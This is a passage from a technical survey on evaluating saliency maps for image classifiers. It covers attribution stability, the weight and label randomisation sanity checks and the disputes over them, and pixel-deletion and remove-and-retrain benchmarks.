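The first term arises because moving the input changes the feature's distance from the baseline, and the second because the path moves too. A point a fraction α of the way along the path moves by α × d, so its gradient changes by at most α × L × d, which averages L × d/2 over the path. The corresponding limit for the raw gradient is L. For pixels between 0 and 1, IG therefore has the lower limit if L is more than twice M. This fits the finding that IG was harder to attack, though a limit doesn't show how much the scores change in practice.

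Networks with ReLU or max units have gradients that jump, so IG may have no such limit for them. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), the IG score of x₁ drops to 0 as soon as x₁ exceeds x₂. Completeness keeps the total score from jumping, because the total follows the prediction, but the way it is divided among the features can still jump.

### A faulty method or an unstable network

Ghorbani and colleagues think the maps differ because the network itself is fragile, not because the methods are broken. The gradient at the altered photograph is the correct gradient for that photograph. This is a full defence of the raw gradient, which only measures the slope at one point.

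The defence is weaker for methods that divide up the prediction, since their own rules can add instability. In the min example, the Shapley value of x₁ barely changes where its IG score drops to 0. The network is the same in both cases, so the drop comes from IG giving all the credit to the limiting feature.

Stability is also a poor goal by itself. An edge detector's map would barely change under faint noise, but it contains no information about the network. Still, a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy needs to know if the map would highlight a different area for a slightly different scan, whatever the cause.

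If the network itself makes the maps unstable, one option is to train a smoother network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that, in a one-layer model, the stability of both the gradient and IG depends on the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. The paper combines adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. However, the resulting saliency maps explain the new network, not the original one.

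Other researchers change the method. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) produces maps that are guaranteed to stay the same if the image changes by less than a certain amount. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow IG's path but divide each change in the output among the pixels in proportion to exp(g²/τ), where g is a pixel's gradient and τ is a setting. Increasing τ makes the shares more even. Across eleven networks, the scores were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method.

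Some of that stability comes from giving every pixel a share, including pixels the network ignores. For a network that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, with both rising from 0 to 1 and τ set to 3 as in the experiments, x₁ gets 0.58 and x₂ gets 0.42. IG gives them 1 and 0. The new method therefore violates the dummy axiom. With a very large τ, it would give all pixels the same score, which would be perfectly stable but useless for comparing them. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that a large τ makes it harder to tell features apart by their scores. On tests that remove or restore pixels, their method led by only 0.44% on average. Those tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they can't detect credit that every pixel receives equally.

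## Experiments that scramble the model or its labels

Adding faint noise to a photograph should leave its saliency map roughly unchanged, but destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Randomisation tests check for that change by scrambling the network's weights or its training labels. A method such as an edge detector can fail these tests even though it does well when researchers make small changes to the input.

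### The two tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed both tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. They then scrambled the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights were left, comparing each new map with the original. In a variant, they scrambled only one layer at a time and kept the rest trained.

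"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of them. A network can only do this by memorising the images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. The paper then compared this network's saliency maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map stayed the same after a network was retrained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

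The weight test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they scrambled in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only the smaller networks. They measured how similar two maps were in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores
- the rank correlation of the scores without their signs
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
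- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in the two maps (HOG)

Each of the four measures is 1 for identical maps. Each averaged within 0.002 of zero in comparisons between the gradient maps of 50 photographs and random noise.

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Their maps did not change on any of the networks as the weights were randomised. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, Guided Backpropagation drew virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones. Shuffling the labels changed its maps of digits, but the maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

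Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two guided methods did.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Some methods produced maps strikingly similar to that output, and Guided Backpropagation and its variants came closest by SSIM. A network with a single convolutional layer suggests why edges appear. Its gradient at each pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are active. The same ReLUs are active throughout an even stretch of sky, so the gradient is the same everywhere in it. At the edge of a bird's wing, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. The bird's outline can therefore show up whether or not the network has learned anything about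 birds, and a viewer may take it as evidence that the network recognised one.

### Integrated Gradients and the missing signs

The results for IG and gradient times input were harder to interpret. On Inception v3, the bird's shape was still visible in the maps after several stages of scrambling, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

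An earlier workshop version of the paper claimed that methods like IG lack sensitivity to a network's weights. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent IG, replied that June in *A Note About*. They re-examined the IG results on handwritten digits and attributed them to two choices in the analysis.

One was dropping the signs. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero on digits too.

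The other was counting black pixels, which always score zero with a black baseline. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same digit agree on those pixels automatically. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is approximately

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²).

If two maps are zero at the same pixels and have unrelated positive scores elsewhere, their expected rank correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. The nearly perfect correlation in the workshop paper could therefore arise even if the nonzero scores were unrelated.

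Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels. The unsigned correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, but it settled around 0.4 instead of zero. They attributed the remaining correlation to IG's multiplication by the distance from the baseline, which scrambling doesn't change. To check this, they multiplied images by random vectors and compared the results. The average correlation was 0.424, so IG maps should correlate at about 0.4 even if the gradients before and after scrambling are unrelated.

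This account is convincing for digits, the only images the reply covers, but it explains less about photographs, where few pixels are exactly black. Adebayo and colleagues also computed SSIM and HOG on signed maps, so discarding signs can't explain why those measures stayed high. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline probably explains more. In a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is pure noise, but IG with a black baseline gives a noisy copy of the image. Some resemblance to the image is reasonable for a method that divides a prediction among pixels, because a bright pixel is further from black than a dim one, and it misleads only viewers who think the network must have learned the outline.

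Because IG satisfies completeness, the sum of its scores also reflects the damage to the network, and this sum approached zero as the scrambling went on. But the software stretched every map to the full range of brightness, so the picture looked just as strong. Adebayo and colleagues argued that such properties make no difference to how people perceive a map. Sundararajan and Taly conceded that people look at the picture rather than the numbers, that careless drawing can lose information, and that more work was needed on how viewers interpret the difference. They also said they had not shown that IG is trustworthy. The final version of the 2018 paper reports the correlation both with and without the scores' signs, so the two sides largely agree about the numbers for IG.

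### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained how a map can look so good without any learned weights. They started with a random network with one convolutional layer. Each filter is a small grid of random weights that the network compares with one patch of the image at a time. The ReLU is active when the patch is similar enough to the filter to give a positive result.

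Suppose a patch has two pixels, with values (1, 0), and the network has many filters of each of four kinds: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two kinds are active on this patch. Each filter feeds the output through another random weight, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The gradient is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by its weight. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving noise.

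Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative terms, so it adds up only active filters with a weight of +1. Their average is halfway between (1, 1) and (1, −1), at (1, 0), which is the patch itself. The same happens at every patch, so the map is a copy of the image.

Small filters are essential, because reproducing a large patch takes far more random filters than reproducing a small one. Nie and colleagues estimated that a few thousand filters at most would closely reproduce patches of 3 × 3 colour pixels. In a network where every unit takes the whole image as input, 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

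Training does affect the Guided Backpropagation map. In a VGG-16 image classifier with random weights, the method reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a cat. In the trained network, much of the background disappeared. The trained filters respond to edges and certain other patterns, and patches without them drop out of the map, which can make it look as if the network had picked out the cat. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and scrambled the layers after them, the map stayed almost the same. Those later layers combine the detected patterns into a score for each label, so the map is also nearly the same for every label. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

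*When Explanations Lie* traces the failure of many methods that modify backpropagation to the way the signals they pass back converge. For example, some LRP rules pass back only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends twice its score to the matching unit below and once its score to the other. A signal that starts as (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). One that starts as (0, 1) becomes (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). After three layers, the two signals are nearly the same, so the result hardly depends on the label. Methods that use the ordinary gradient, or that only run the model and record its outputs, avoid this problem.

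*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably. It argues that they show the input information the network uses in its decision, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for the inputs. This fits the trained VGG-16, whose map leaves out what the filters discard. On this interpretation, the maps are not attributions in the usual sense, because they don't show which label the information supports.

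### How noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned how well the randomisation test ranks methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP ranked low under randomisation but beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG in an occlusion test, which covered highlighted regions with blurred patches. Occlusion tests have their own problems, as they acknowledge, so the conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong. They also gave two reasons to doubt the randomisation test.

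One criticism concerns the similarity measures. SSIM depends on the covariance between two patches, which is zero on average if the patches are unrelated, so a method that ignored the network and filled each map with fresh random numbers would get nearly the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove that the same is true of rank correlation and a normalised squared error. In the 2018 paper's calibration, a comparison with pure noise gives a similarity of about zero, which would count as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise, so a low similarity for the gradient could mean that its map reflects the weights, that it is noisy, or both.

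The other reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should give it a low score before and after the scrambling. ResNets, a common type of classifier, also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 labels remained correlated with the original scores. The map also barely changed, which is correct if the output barely changed.

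Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and a layer with random weights sums them. If the strong group contributes positively, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions that strongly activated the trained lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever the weights above them.

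Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, a method they defend here. But the noise argument is a mathematical result and does not depend on LRP. The second argument is strong for partly scrambled networks and weaker once every layer is random. It doesn't account for the results for Guided Backpropagation, whose map of the X-ray persisted after every learned weight was randomised.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model changes. They recommend using the test only to detect whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

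### When the correct map should stay the same

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A trained network uses the digit, and a random one can respond to little else, so a correct map might highlight the digit for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can therefore fail the 2018 tests because of the task rather than a flaw in the method. Many ImageNet photographs pose the same problem because they have one object in the middle.

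One group of researchers designed tasks where a trained network and one with random weights should rely on different parts of the image. In one task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. Guided Backpropagation's maps for this network were clearly different from its maps for a random one.

In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. They trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the raw gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The last task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Both methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but highlighted both photographs for a random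 network.

These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They are compatible with the theory that it partly recovers the input, because the trained layers determine which patches get through. They don't address its other weakness, insensitivity to the class label, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained on different tasks. Somebody who asks "why an espresso and not a baboon?" needs a comparison of labels within one network, which Nie and colleagues made. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists mostly of example maps judged by eye.

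The choice of network can matter as much as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scrambled three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed, using 15 detections:

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | IG |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
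| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these scores. Guided Backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods behave alike on that network. On Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers devised the scoring rules themselves, but the point about ReLUs doesn't depend on those rules. A method's test results on one network may not hold for another.

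### Repairing the weight test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) examined them in more detail.

Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) reduces noise in the maps by averaging them over 50 noisy copies of the image, for both the trained and the scrambled network, before comparing them. It also scrambles the layers from the input up, so that the trained lower layers don't survive until the end. The averaging raised the similarity for the gradient and SmoothGrad and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation, as the noise argument predicts. But the gap between the best and worst methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains a small part of the differences between methods.

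Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The test result is the relative rise in entropy when every weight becomes random:

(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

If the trained network's scores split evenly between two bins and the random network's among four, the entropy doubles and the result is 1. The reasoning is that a network should produce a less orderly map once randomisation has removed what it learned.

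Under this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every network. Random maps scored lower than under the original test, an improvement, but in some settings they still narrowly beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

The new ranking also has a weakness, because a histogram doesn't show where the scores are. Moving every score to a different pixel would leave the entropy unchanged, so a method could highlight entirely different pixels after scrambling and still get a result of zero. The opposite error is possible with Guided Backpropagation, which copies the whole photograph for a random VGG-16 but omits much of the background for a trained one. The fuller copy has more varied scores, so the entropy may rise even though both maps mainly show the photograph.

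Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test was, by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the two repaired tests ranked first in all 16 comparisons. But the highest reliability score was 0.74 out of 1, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

By their account, all the methods in the study pass the original test if any change in the map counts as a pass. This includes Guided Backpropagation, which failed in 2018. The disagreement is partly over how much change is enough, and neither version of the test sets a threshold.

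### Tests on transformers and other recent networks

Most of the early experiments used convolutional networks. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the weight test to Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model. In tests on three forecasts with five sets of random weights, full scrambling made the maps from IG, RISE (which hides random parts of the input and records the effect) and ViT-CX (a method for vision transformers) almost uniform. This is about as clear a pass as the test can produce, but *GeoXplain* treats a pass as necessary for a trustworthy map, not as proof that the map is scientifically valid.

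*qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own maps, and the results depended heavily on the similarity measure. The paper used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same proportions. IG changed the most, scoring 0.628, while the transformer's own map scored 0.963, which suggests that it barely changed. But the map's patch rankings before and after scrambling were negatively correlated, and only 10.9% of the patches in the top tenth stayed there, when chance alone would give 10%.

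Both results can hold for the same map if it is smooth and has no negative scores. For example, if three patches score 10, 11 and 9 in one map and 10, 9 and 11 in another, the cosine between the maps is 0.987 even though the ranking is reversed. RISE and an attention-based method had cosines even closer to 1, and their rankings also deteriorated. The shared background brightness of such maps probably raises the cosine.

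*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a disagreement in the other direction on VGG-16. After the last three layers were scrambled, maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, but their SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. SSIM alone would not have shown how little the ranking had changed.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and reports HOG and an unsigned rank correlation on 565 photographs. This avoids only part of the problem, since noise also does well on rank correlation and dropping the signs caused much of the 2018 dispute. In the paper's test, scrambling all of a ResNet-50 made its output independent of every region of the image, so LIME and KernelSHAP gave every region the same score. These flat maps are correct for such a network, and the paper counts them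 as a similarity of zero, so both methods pass, though in an unusual way.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combines Efficient MPRT, which randomises weights, with a test that compares the maps for two different labels on the same network. The second test checks for the fault that Nie and colleagues found, without randomising weights. It can mislead when a shared class dominates both explanations, because the maps then look alike for a good reason.

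### What a pass and a fail show

It is easy to invent a useless method that passes these tests. For example, a method could assign one of the network's first 50,176 weights to each pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph. The map would change completely when the weights were scrambled or the network was retrained on shuffled labels, but it would contain no information about the photograph. Passing shows that the map depends on the model, not that the highlighted pixels mattered to the prediction. Passing by a wider margin is no evidence of a better method if noise can produce that margin.

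A fail is more useful than a pass if the researchers kept the signs of the scores, left out pixels that must score zero, scrambled the whole network and checked more than one similarity measure. It then shows that the map can't help a viewer tell the trained network from the scrambled one on those images. That is reason enough for a developer who suspects that training has gone wrong not to use the method on that network. A hospital looking at the Guided Backpropagation map of the X-ray would have seen the same bones highlighted even if the network had learned nothing.

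The map could still be right about the trained network, because the trained and scrambled networks might both respond to the same bones. Scrambling the weights can't show whether the map is right, since it replaces the network whose prediction the map is supposed to explain.

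## Experiments that remove the highlighted pixels

A deletion test erases pixels from the image and leaves the network unchanged. If the pixels with the highest saliency scores produced the prediction, erasing them should lower the predicted class's score faster than erasing other pixels would. Researchers have used this idea since 2015, and much of the later work examines what else could lower the class score.

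### Ranking, removing and measuring

The paper that introduced LRP flipped the pixels of black-and-white images one at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs:

1. Compute the map and rank small regions of the image from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top region with random colours and run the network again.
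3. Continue down the ranking, recording the network's score after each step.

If f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score after k steps out of L, the result for one image is the average drop:

(1/(L + 1)) × Σ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed from k = 0 to L.

A larger result means a better ranking. Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 × 9 pixels and 100 steps, which erased 15.7% of each image. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP did best, followed by deconvolution (an older relative of Guided Backpropagation) and then the gradient. On one dataset the gradient's ranking did worse than a random order. Several of the researchers had invented LRP, but the procedure doesn't depend on LRP's rules. A better reason for caution, which the researchers give themselves, is that the gradient measures the response to small changes and wasn't designed for a test that erases whole regions.

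*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that many later papers use. The deletion test removes pixels in order of saliency, from highest to lowest, and measures the area under the curve of the network's score, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from an image with almost no detail and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

The map that scores better on one test can score worse on the other. Suppose a photograph shows two birds, each with a head and a body, and the network outputs 1 if at least one bird is complete and 0 otherwise. One map ranks the whole left bird first, and another ranks the two heads first.

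| Order of the regions | Score during deletion | Deletion area | Score during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left head, left body, right head, right body | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| Left head, right head, left body, right body | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

The deletion test ranks the map that highlights the two heads first, because removing them leaves neither bird complete, while the insertion test ranks the map that highlights the left bird first, because that bird alone is enough for the prediction. The two tests would always rank maps the same way if the network simply added up a contribution from each region and both tests used the same filler for missing regions.

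Petsiuk and colleagues also use different fillers for deletion and insertion. They delete pixels by setting them to a constant colour, because networks are good at inferring what lies under a small blurred patch. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because a network might mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon. Blurring makes such false evidence less likely.

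*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran both tests on ImageNet photographs. XRAI, one of the methods in the table, scores connected regions instead of single pixels.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
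| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| IG | 0.27 | 0.029 |

The two columns rank the methods in nearly opposite order, with a rank correlation of about −0.75. RISE, XRAI and LIME, which produce smooth or connected regions, take the last three places in deletion. The other four methods score individual pixels. Deleting scattered pixels leaves a photograph full of black specks, and the network may fail because of the specks, regardless of what they cover. That would give pixel-level methods an advantage in deletion that has little to do with whether their scores are right.

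### How much of the fall comes from strange images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained a new network from scratch on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the first network had not been trained on images like these.

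ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A good map should make accuracy fall sharply. Because the new network was trained on images with blank pixels, the fall should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input.

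The experiment was large. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, the bird dataset Birdsnap and the food dataset Food 101, removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting. They compared the methods with two controls that ignore the network: a random ranking and an edge detector. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
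|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| IG, black baseline | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three datasets, whereas ordinary SmoothGrad mostly did not.

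Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random at every removal level, but in their figures Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets at 10% removal. The ranking of the basic methods also depends on the removal level. On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation beat IG up to 70% removal but did worse than IG at 90%.

The basic methods did poorly partly because ROAR removed pixels in order of signed score, starting with the highest. It therefore removed pixels with large negative scores last, even though they may matter a great deal to the network. When the researchers ranked pixels by squared score, which ignores the sign, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone fell far short of explaining the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

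In a later experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, IG and Guided Backpropagation also did poorly, while Grad-CAM did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by either IG or Guided Backpropagation were removed.

### A test of the data more than the network

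Although retraining removes one source of confusion, it means that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is better seen as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

Suppose a network recognises the cabbage butterflies in the photographs only by the leaf, and a correct map highlights the leaf. When ROAR removes the leaf from every photograph and trains a new network, that network can learn to recognise the insect instead. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the correct map a poor result.

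Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network differs from the original and that ROAR can miss features that duplicate each other, but they argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. Testing several removal levels should help with duplicates, since accuracy drops suddenly when the last copy is removed.

Their demonstration on artificial data is less favourable to ROAR than they suggest. Each example had 16 features, which all shared a noise signal, but only four contained information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which they treat as misleading. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

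But a linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the 12 uninformative features, because they help cancel the shared noise in the other four. The original model did depend on them, so the quick fall was the correct result for anyone who wants to know what that model uses. Retraining hid this dependence because the retrained models cancelled the noise in another way.

### When the hole gives away the answer

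A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A perfect map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The perfect map then appears worthless, because the retrained network can use the position of the hole to get every answer right.

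They describe the problem with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the label, x′ the altered image and M the mask, meaning the pattern of removed pixels. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The third would cancel the second if the mask were hard to make out in the altered image, but when every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is plainly visible and the third term is close to zero.

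To see how much the masks revealed about the label, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to IG, compared with 85% for complete images. A random mask carries no information about the label, so this leak may partly explain why ordinary methods did worse than random in ROAR.

One remedy is to fill the removed pixels so that the gap is hard to see. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. In a comparison of IG and three variants that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, IG with SmoothGrad ranked last when the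 pixels were filled with a fixed colour, but first when they were filled with the neighbour average.

The filler also affected how well different versions of the test agreed. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under each version and computed the correlation between the rankings:

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first vs lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
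| Highest scores first vs lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, highest scores first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, lowest scores first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a better filler for the removed pixels, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so ROAD ("remove and debias") skips that step. Testing IG took 33 seconds with ROAD and over an hour with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network, which addresses the objection that retraining produces a different one.

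These figures are for CIFAR-10, but Rong and colleagues report that experiments on larger photographs of food supported them. Agreement between two versions of a test is encouraging but doesn't show that either is right, because both could share a bias.

### Blurring a map improves its result

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They started with two pixel rankings that did not depend on any network. They removed random pixels from photographs of birds under one ranking, and a single random rectangle of the same total area under the other.

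| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle does far better by ROAR's standard simply because of its shape. A network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't do the same when the rectangle covers the whole bird.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. They tested two filters, a Gaussian and one that replaces each score with the highest score nearby, on three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. The Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. The other filter improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76. Some gains were small, and the comparisons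 overlap, but the trend is clear. Grad-CAM was the exception, probably because its maps are so coarse that a little more blur hardly changes them.

This fits the results of the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM led because its maps were smooth, and when they smoothed the maps from their own method, its result rose to about the same level. Hooker and colleagues had also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods spread their deletions more widely. Some of the large gap in Hooker and colleagues' results may therefore come from the shape of the deleted area, though nobody has shown that all of it does.

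In an extreme example, an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label always equals the first. An attribution method ranks the first pixel higher for some networks and the second pixel higher for others. A fixed map that always ranks the first pixel higher contains no information about the network, yet it gets the best possible ROAR result, because removing the first pixel removes all information about the label.

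Retraining controls for strange images, so Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible ways to measure faithfulness. But the two-pixel example shows that a good ROAR result needn't depend on the network at all. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD but report how patchy each method's masks are next to its result, so that readers can see whether smoothness might account for a lead. On their three datasets, patchiness alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy between unblurred maps.

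### How far the measures can be trusted

Even when the procedure is fixed, the attribution method that scores best changes from image to image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), by Tomsett and colleagues, measured how consistently the methods rank across images using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether judges agree. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and about 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. A value below 0.65 is commonly taken as a sign of unreliability. The highest value for any version of the deletion test was 0.48, and that version included an edge detector among the methods ranked.

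A measure this noisy can still give a stable average over thousands of photographs, which may be enough for a researcher comparing methods. That average is much less useful to a doctor with one scan, because the method that scores best on average may do badly on that scan.

Different measures also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular measures, and that the method ranked first by one measure was often ranked last by another.

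Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that we should expect this. They think the usual definition of faithfulness leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They prove that three established measures can each reverse the ranking given by another:

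- Comprehensiveness removes the top features and measures the drop in the score. A large drop is good.
- Sufficiency keeps only the top features and measures the drop. A small drop is good.
- Infidelity alters the input at random, uses the attribution scores to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error. A small error is good.

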